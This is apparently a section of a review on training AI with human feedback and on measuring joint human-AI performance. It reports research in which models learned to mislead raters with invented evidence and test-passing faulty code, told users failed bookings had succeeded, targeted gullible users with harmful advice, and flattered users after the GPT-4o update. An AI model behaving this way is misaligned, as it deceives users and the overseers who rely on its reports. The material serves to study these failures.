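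Users have found similar methods themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who changed ChatGPT's custom instructions or asked it to identify gaps and biases in their thinking, but it did not test whether their results improved. Neutral wording may help. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a study by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy increased when users made a statement instead of asking a question, and again when they expressed conviction. "Is this program overfitting or underfitting?" should therefore lead to less agreement than "I'm sure it's underfitting". But the student first has to realise that her diagnosis is an assumption, and the people who most need neutral wording may be the least likely to realise this.

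Developers can change the assistant instead, as Naveed and Fain did with their objective version, although people approved of it less. A more focused method is to have the AI address a particular misconception. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people talked to an AI about a false belief they held about psychology. Immediately afterwards, they rated their belief in it at 51 on average, compared with 86 for people who had a neutral conversation with an AI.

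*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK schools in which pupils who used a tutor called LearnLM resolved their misconceptions about as often as those with human tutors. The estimated difference was 0.4 percentage points in LearnLM's favour, with an interval from 2.5 points worse to 3.3 points better. Pre-written hints also resolved the misconception 86% of the time, so many of the misconceptions were probably easy to correct.

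It is easier to build a tutor that corrects mistakes in school exercises, because the answers and common mistakes are already known. When a user is debugging a new program, they aren't known in advance. An assistant could form its own diagnosis before it reads the user's, then show her where the two differ. The random number sets in Batista and Griffiths' game were similar in that the evidence did not depend on the person's guess. An independent diagnosis can still be wrong, but a disagreement would at least give the user a reason to test both ideas.

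A user might get a more independent answer by starting a new conversation, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree more when their context includes earlier exchanges. In the experiments on debugging, emails and number rules, people used the AI only briefly. In a project that lasts weeks, an assistant would have far more of the user's opinions to draw on, and a wrong idea from the first day could shape much more of the work before anyone tested it.

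## Training on approval: laboratory tests and deployed products

The agreeable chatbots in the debugging and email experiments were instructed to agree. A developer can also produce such a chatbot accidentally by training it on people's approval. RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, and raters can only mark down errors they notice.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. Raters approve 95% of its correct answers, but they also approve 70% of its wrong ones because they spot only 30% of the errors. If the model always answers confidently, raters approve 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80% of its answers. If they approve "I'm not sure" 50% of the time, admitting doubt would get more approval than answering confidently only if raters spotted more than 80% of the errors.

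Making wrong answers more convincing can also raise approval more than making more answers correct. If training raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 50%, approval rises by 2.5 points. If it instead makes the wrong answers convincing enough that raters spot only two errors in ten, approval rises by 6 points.

### A well-known test and its repair

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. In their reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes with the story and the argument to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

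The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs. The table compares people's judgements before and after this training:

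| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers between 6 and 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote faulty code that passed every test the students thought of. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

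In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that most of the reading task was impossible. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program kept only 482 tokens of each. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the text. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. In the reruns, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

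In a setup like this, the model lacks the facts it would need to be right more often, and the reward model can't check them, so the model can raise its score almost only by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

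One check by Chandna and colleagues complicates their explanation that missing text caused the decline in accuracy. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy. But the newer model or the reasoning step stopped the decline, so the missing text can't be its whole cause.

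They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would mislead people. The other reward model, which had learned from judgements of similar arguments, had not seen the stories either, but they did not rerun the reading task with it. In the programming task, they found that the training program truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they did not retrain that model to find out.

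Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because people who supervise an AI can't check everything. This is a reasonable argument for limiting what the reward model saw, since someone reading 250 words a minute could read only about a fifth of an average story in the three minutes allowed. It is a much weaker reason for cutting the story for the model that had to answer, because a developer who wants correct answers would let that model read the text.

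The original study tested real people, and the trained model's arguments misled them more often, even though they had the story in front of them. So persuasion learned from a reward model that lacks the facts can also work on people. But the study is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF, where the model can do the task and the reward model has the relevant text, has the same effect.

### Paid annotators and users

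Wen's experiment was about feedback from annotators, people a developer pays to judge answers. Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but consider it a different case.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When the user gives the rating, the model does have information about its rater, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

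Suppose 2% of people approve of flattery 90% of the time and of frank answers 50% of the time. The other 98% approve of flattery 20% of the time and of frank answers 70% of the time. A model that can't tell the two groups apart earns 69.6% approval by being frank with everyone and 21.4% by flattering everyone. A model that can recognise the 2% earns 70.4% by flattering them and being frank with the rest. A developer who looks only at the average would hardly notice the gain of 0.8 percentage points, even though the assistant now flatters the 2% instead of giving them frank answers.

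Williams and colleagues produced this kind of targeting in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process over several rounds. In a therapy setting, 2% of the simulated users were gullible and gave good ratings when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

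In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the failure. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded. This case seems more realistic than the therapy one because it doesn't require gullible users. Most users of an AI agent see its report but not every step it took.

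To prevent the harm, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

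These experiments show what training on users' ratings can produce, but not how often it does so in practice. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which approval and good conduct conflict and, partly for ethical reasons, did not involve real users. Users can also be better judges than annotators. Someone who runs code on her own project may find a fault within seconds that an annotator would miss, and she knows what she wanted the code to do.

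### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

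The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had checked it in several ways before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
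| Specific test for sycophancy | None among the launch checks |

OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These measures were close to what the new training signal rewarded, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to please people at their own expense. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it came from a different kind of judgement.

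The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early.

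It is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI said only that the signal had "likely" amplified the shift, and in neither of its two accounts did it report training a version with all the other changes but without that signal. Such a comparison would have shown whether memory and the other changes could have produced a similar model by themselves.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer, for example after following impulsive advice and losing a friend. It would help less when a person never discovers that a belief is false, or when the assistant has changed the person's goal.

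### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

In a large-scale study, Anthropic compared users' ratings with signs of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which the company's assistant, Claude, might distort a person's beliefs (for example, by confirming an unfounded belief that strangers are following them), replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values (for example, by writing a break-up message that they send unchanged).

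An automated classifier rated about 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. It found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 and severe potential for actions against the person's values in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate cases were more common. Conversations about relationships and health had some of the highest rates, while those about software development had rates near zero.

To see how users felt about such conversations, they sampled more than 500,000 others in which people had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern changed when the text suggested that harm had actually occurred:

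| Kind of distortion | Potential for harm | Signs that harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The method would produce part of this pattern by itself. Anthropic describes the results roughly as people recognising bad advice once they act on it, except when it has given them a false belief. But the researchers found harmful actions largely through expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who write this will probably not give a thumbs-up. They found false beliefs through statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users. People who acted on bad advice without regretting it, or who regretted it later and never told Claude, are missing from the second column.

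The first column has less of this problem, since the classifier checked for risky patterns whether or not the user was happy. That column gives a good reason not to train on such ratings without other safeguards, and a reward model may not provide those safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that, on artificial prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes still preferred the response with more potential for harm.

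The study provides little evidence about how well people and AI solve technical problems together. Its measures concern beliefs, values and personal decisions, and the initial filter removed purely technical conversations from the main sample. Programmers' feedback could be much more reliable, because they are unlikely to approve of a program that doesn't run.

### Code that programmers accept

Programmers provide a plentiful preference signal when they accept or reject suggested edits. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor uses these choices to train its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Cursor reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that the company releases new versions to users throughout the day and trains on their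 responses.

A system like this can also learn when to show nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 2 points, a rejected one scores −1, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, showing the suggestion scores 2p − (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than one third. A model that maximises this reward will withhold suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance, even without a set limit on how often it interrupts.

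Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers would then have benefited from fewer interruptions, though the figures don't show that the accepted code was any better.

Acceptance is a fairly good signal here because the programmer usually knows what she is about to type, the suggestion is short, and she can undo it immediately. These reasons don't apply to a chatbot's advice about a marriage. In the terms of the example at the start of this section, she spots a much larger share of the errors. The signal gets worse when a suggestion is long or contains a fault that appears only with unusual data, because she may accept it before anything goes wrong.

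Acceptance also depends on the programmer and the moment. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found in a large industrial dataset that personal coding habits and project-specific preferences helped distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the best predictor was how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions. Developers who were typing quickly and steadily were less likely to want one.

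A model can raise its acceptance rate by choosing better moments to suggest code as well as by writing better code. Programmers benefit from both, but a company that treats the rate as a measure of code quality will misjudge its progress. It might conclude that a model has become worse when the model has only gained many users who rarely accept suggestions.

Conversational coding agents need a different signal because users often have no button to press. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets out rules for inferring approval from the user's next message. Calling a function that the agent wrote counts as acceptance, although a user can build on a function for days before discovering that it is wrong. "Okay, next step" counts as neutral because the user may just be moving on. These rules discard a lot of data, but they avoid treating every silence as approval.

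A developer can also train a model on judgements of quality instead of on whether users accept its suggestions. For GitHub Copilot's edit suggestions, GitHub designed an automated grader to score the model's proposals, so it could train on code that nobody had labelled. This removes the influence of a programmer's mood and habits. But a grader that misses a certain kind of fault creates the same incentive as a human rater who misses it.

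### Learning from corrected answers

When people correct a model's answers instead of only accepting or rejecting them, a company can train its next model on the corrected answers. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies what happens when this process repeats. If people improve the model's answers on average, each new model starts from a higher level, until people can no longer improve the answers. If people make the answers worse, each model learns from worse data than the one before.

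A company may not be able to tell these two cases apart. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its doctors' final diagnoses and scores it by how often it agrees with them. The score can approach 100% while the model and the doctors make the same mistakes. Sühr and colleagues call the end of the cycle a stable point. There may be several stable points, some much better than others.

They tested part of this theory with knapsack problems, in which people choose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer as a share of the maximum value. A total of 1,408 people completed the study, and 1,289 remained in the analysis. Some worked alone and others received suggestions from one of six models of different quality:

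| Suggestions | Average value of the model's solution | Average value of people's final solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People using the weakest model did much better than the model alone, but they may have done slightly worse than people working without it, though that difference could be due to chance. With the strongest model, people did better than those working alone, which is augmentation, but not measurably better than the model alone, so there was no clear synergy.

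Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions, not people's answers, and used the results to estimate what retraining on people's answers would do. If people's results rose in a straight line between the weakest and strongest models, a model that started at 72% would lead to final answers worth 89.4%. A second model that copied those answers perfectly would lead to 92.2%, and a third to 92.6%. Further rounds would add almost nothing, and the researchers put the stable point at around 92%.

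This is higher than people managed alone, so learning from corrections seems useful here. But the last 8% would remain out of reach, and a company that measured only agreement with its users would not see the gap. Real retraining could also give different results, because a model that learns from people makes different mistakes from one that learns from optimal solutions, and people may find its mistakes harder to notice.

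People sometimes submitted the worse of two solutions, their own or the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. Always submitting the better one would have easily recovered some of the missing value, particularly with the stronger models. A bonus for good solutions made no measurable difference, at least among people working without suggestions. Where a program can score the answers, it should therefore compare them itself and use the better one as training data.

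### What the ratings would have been otherwise

A company that records millions of ratings still doesn't know how the same people would have rated different answers. Suppose people who ask for reassurance give a thumbs-up to 80% of their conversations whatever the assistant writes, while everyone else does so 60% of the time. Reassuring conversations will then have better ratings than average, even if franker answers would have pleased the same people just as much. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ratings of such alternative answers.

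Trends over time raise a similar problem. The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The models may have contributed, but a change in what people rate could also explain part of the rise. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about simple failures and two with potential for harm. If a better model eliminates 40 of the complaints, the same two conversations make up 3.3% of the total instead of 2%.

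A control group solves this problem only if the researchers also measure something other than approval. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update compared versions of the model and still favored the worse one. Cursor is in a good position to run a better test because it releases new models often. It could randomly assign programmers to versions trained with and without the acceptance signal, then check a month later how much of the accepted code they had needed to rewrite.

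## Pooled results and the measurement of joint outcomes

A randomised trial at Cursor could show whether one training signal leads to better code in one editor. To learn how well people and AI systems perform together more generally, researchers pool experiments in a meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose distinction between augmentation and synergy appears in the opening section, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

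### What 106 experiments add up to

Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro's team converted each comparison into Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation between participants

The exact formula includes a slight correction for small samples. If people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with an AI average 66.4 with the same spread, g is about 0.64. Augmentation compares the person and AI together with the person alone, while synergy compares them with whichever of the two performs better alone. Many experiments tested several systems or measures, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 effects. The statistical model accounted for the fact that effects from the same experiment are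 not independent.

| Experiments | Effects | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Choosing or estimating an answer | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The 95% confidence interval for the overall synergy effect runs from −0.39 to −0.07. The two figures in the last row are the same because the person is better than the AI in that case.

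The method is slightly biased towards this negative result. If the person, the AI and the pair are all equally good, chance will make either the person or the AI score a little higher than the other, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. But with 50 participants and a precisely measured AI, this bias is at most about 0.06, so it can't explain much of the loss.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. That would fit the earlier example, in which people improved on the AI's bird classifications but made its verdicts on hotel reviews worse. For creative tasks, they suggest that the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. The evidence for synergy on these tasks is thin, since the confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, but results were significantly better for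 creative tasks than for decision tasks.

The pooled results don't isolate preference feedback. The researchers recorded whether the AI explained its answers or reported its confidence, for example, but not whether people steered it by showing which options were better. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, so the averages mostly measure how well people use advice. These roles are nearly reversed when a banner designer clicks on the better of two versions, because she supplies the information and the program decides what to try next.

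Three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and two of those come closer to steering. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients. The AI's assessments were then 93% accurate, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for therapists alone. In the other, people edited AI-drafted summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Feedback therefore produced synergy in one case and a loss in the other, and two cases are too few to generalise from.

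The AI systems are also old. Many were simple statistical models, and in some experiments the researchers simulated an AI. The average synergy effect was −0.59 with simple models and −0.02 with deep learning. It also rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, although the last figure could be due to chance. From these results, a reader in 2023 might have expected synergy to become normal as AI improved.

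### Generative AI and a rising baseline

That hasn't happened in the experiments published since. In AutoAnalysis, a 2026 project that collected 1,955 effects from work with generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues report an average augmentation effect of 0.53 and an average synergy effect of −0.35. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight that differed most from the rest, so its direction is more certain than its size.

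The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. However, a standard correction for missing studies left the estimate unchanged.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, based on a different company's model, checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if that check missed nothing, up to about 10% of all the papers could still have errors in their extracted numbers.

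Both kinds of effect were larger when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is the most useful lead in the new data for designers of preference-guided systems, where the AI often generates options and the person judges them. But the analysis compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

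Synergy can become negative even as the pair's work improves. If an AI working alone improves from 70 points to 90 while the pair improves from 75 to 87, synergy falls from 5 points to −3.

The AI's solo performance has risen very fast. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

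| Date | Model or agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of those tested | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the middle figure, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the last, along with scores of 18% to 21% for three other recent models. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months. An experiment that compared a human-AI pair with the best AI of October 2025 may therefore have been out of date before it reached a journal, and AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed work.

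The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents professional software and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This critic does much the same job as a person giving feedback. If an experiment lets people send drafts back but gives the AI only one attempt when it works alone, researchers could credit the person with a benefit that comes from revising.

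The index also leaves out much of the work in which preference feedback should matter most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interacting with people, and every brief contained all the information needed to do the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not imply that AI can take over whole digital professions. A client who can describe exactly the ring she wants can already hand over more of the work to AI than a client who needs to see designs before she can decide.

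### Ratings, effort and results

Measuring all three conditions takes far more resources than asking people to rate how the work went. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tested whether these ratings reflect the quality of the result and the effort it took. They analysed 184 sessions in which people and an AI agent planned a trip, analysed a table of data or wrote a review of related research, along with 42 sessions in which students used a chatbot to analyse a dataset and make a chart.

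Their productivity index for a session is

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A language model scores the quality of the finished product from 1 to 5. The cost is the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the AI wrote, because reading usually takes less effort than writing.

Among sessions whose travel plans received the top quality score, the number of weighted tokens used ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. Scoring only the plans would have rated the sessions at both ends of this range as equally successful.

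The index can rank a poor session that used few tokens above a good one that used many. Suppose the average session in a task has a quality of 3.5 and uses 12,000 tokens, with standard deviations of 1 point and 10,000 tokens. A session that reaches 4.5 with 32,000 tokens scores 1 − 2 = −1, while one that stops at 2.5 after 2,000 tokens scores −1 + 1 = 0. Imai and colleagues found that their main results held when they changed the relative weights of quality and token use, but no fixed weight suits both a weekend trip and a medical report.

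They then compared people's ratings with the judged quality and with the cost:

| What people rated | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions: quality of the outcome | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Agent sessions: communication | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Agent sessions: satisfaction | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Chart sessions: speed | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Chart sessions: effectiveness | −0.05 | 0.13 |
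| Chart sessions: confidence in the result | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In the last column, only satisfaction shows a reliable penalty for effort. If all the ratings reflected effort, the whole column would be clearly negative. At equal quality, however, the students were more confident in charts that had taken more effort. They may have treated the effort as an investment, as Imai and colleagues suggest, or they may have spent longer checking their work.

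The correlations in the middle column are all close to zero, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to use ratings in place of results. With only 42 chart sessions, the true correlation for charts could be as high as about 0.3, but even then a rating would be a poor guide to the quality of a single session.

Some of the disagreement could come from how the judge model scored the work. Two of the researchers scored a sample using the same rubrics, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 for the agent sessions and 0.74 for the charts. The two researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.81. The model therefore applied the rubrics roughly as people do, but the rubrics may not capture what the user wanted. The model judged each travel plan from the original request and the final plan. If the traveller had decided halfway through that she preferred the coast to the mountains,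 a plan that suited her could have received a low score.

A model that judges current AI accurately may also misjudge the next generation. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, as human evaluators did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to compare two versions of an assistant, but not to decide whether either is as good as a professional.

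One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The client would have to open the 3D file to notice this. A client who compared only the pictures could easily have preferred the fake to a genuine but plainer picture.

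Imai and colleagues also compared the assistant's behavior in the most and least productive quarters of sessions. It asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the most productive quarter and 27% in the least productive, but both groups averaged 1.81 such questions per session. The rate was higher in the most productive quarter because those sessions were shorter, and shorter sessions score higher on the index by definition, so the difference in rate is weak evidence that assistants should ask more questions. Users in the least productive sessions had to correct misunderstandings almost four times as often, which may be the more informative difference. An experiment that told some assistants to ask their questions early could show whether this prevents such corrections.

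### Faster and more accurate, but less popular

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) gives an unusually clear example of preferences that ran against results. In the study, 78 professional annotators had to mark every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. Missing a face in a single frame can reveal someone's identity.

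One group worked without AI recommendations. A second corrected the marks of a "restrained" AI, which marked only faces it was confident about, and a third those of a "zealous" AI, which also marked doubtful ones. Each annotator worked on 24 videos. The accuracy figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of faces found with the share of marks that were right:

| Group | AI alone | Final result | Time per video |
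|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 hours |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 hours |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 hours |

Both groups with an AI did better than people alone and better than their AI alone, which is synergy. The group with the worse of the two AIs saved more time and found more of the faces. Xu and colleagues had predicted this from watching annotators work. Rejecting a false mark takes two clicks, even if it runs through hundreds of frames, whereas adding a missing face can mean adjusting a box in frame after frame. The worse AI marked faces more liberally, so it left people more false marks to reject but fewer missing faces to add. A system that learns from preferences could use the same difference by showing more doubtful options when the user can dismiss them quickly.

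After these videos, the annotators who had used an AI said that it made the job easier than working by hand. All three groups then marked 12 more videos without AI. When the two AI groups compared the methods afterwards, they preferred working by hand in several respects.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference. The annotators may have favoured whichever method they had used last. They were also paid by the hour, so they earned nothing by finishing sooner, and with the AI's marks, some of the less careful annotators seem to have worked to a higher standard than they would have chosen. If the second explanation is right, the preference would be a reasonable judgment of the job but useless as a measure of the videos. Asking half of the annotators to work by hand first would have tested the first explanation.

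People can also misjudge results they have good reason to notice. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. If "20% faster" means a fifth less time, a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took 80. A survey of these developers would therefore have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

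The slowdown reflects the AI tools of early 2025. METR later found that public models could handle software tasks of up to 27 hours, so there is good reason to doubt that the slowdown would be the same today. The misjudgement was human, and better tools won't necessarily correct it. Developers who now report large gains may be right, but their reports alone are weak evidence of how large the gains are.

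These cases are consistent with the earlier experiments in which players chose considerate partners that added nothing to the score, and students rated an agreeable chatbot as highly as one that helped them far more. Ratings therefore can't replace measuring the joint outcome.

### Designing a fair test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its designers should steer an AI by choosing between pairs of drafts. It could give the same briefs to four groups, with these invented results:

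| Condition | Quality (0 to 100) | Designer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Designer alone | 70 | 60 minutes |
| AI alone, with its own critic | 75 | 2 minutes |
| Designer chooses, but the AI ignores the choices | 76 | 25 minutes |
| Designer chooses, and the AI learns from the choices | 80 | 25 minutes |

Steering beats the designer alone by 10 points and the AI alone by 5, so there is both augmentation and synergy. The third condition, which the pooled experiments did not isolate, shows that 4 of the 5 points gained over the AI alone come from what the AI learns. Without that condition, the company couldn't tell whether the designers' preferences had helped or the AI had merely benefited from producing more drafts.

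The quality score has to come from a source other than the designer who steered the AI, such as evaluators who don't know which condition produced each design, or a test of whether customers find the right button. If the goal is to match the designer's own taste, she could instead compare the unlabelled results herself some weeks later, although she might recognise a draft she had chosen.

A single average can also hide the costliest errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very costly mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate overall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI alone makes 15 minor errors and 5 severe ones, while a human-AI pair makes 29 minor errors and 1 severe one. If a minor error costs $1,000 and a severe one $100,000, the AI's errors cost $515,000 and the pair's cost $129,000. Including the person raises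 the number of errors from 20 to 30 but saves $386,000.

Time should be reported separately rather than folded into a combined index. In the design example, steering takes 23 minutes more of the designer's time than letting the AI work alone, and gains 5 points. That gain is worth the time for a national advertising campaign but not for an internal memo, so the reader needs both numbers. Minutes also don't fully measure effort, since a minute spent checking a contract is more tiring than a minute spent choosing colours.

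The AI-alone condition needs the same model, tools and number of revisions as the joint conditions. The company should repeat it whenever the model changes, since this takes almost none of the designers' time. If a new model scores 82 alone, the old joint score of 80 no longer justifies the 25 minutes. But the new model might reach 88 with a designer's steering, and only another round with designers would show whether it would.

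Those rounds need more people than most steering experiments have had. If the standard deviation of quality between designers is 12.5 points, the company would need about 150 designers in each of the last two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point benefit of learning from their choices. It could use fewer if every designer worked under both conditions, in random order and on different briefs.
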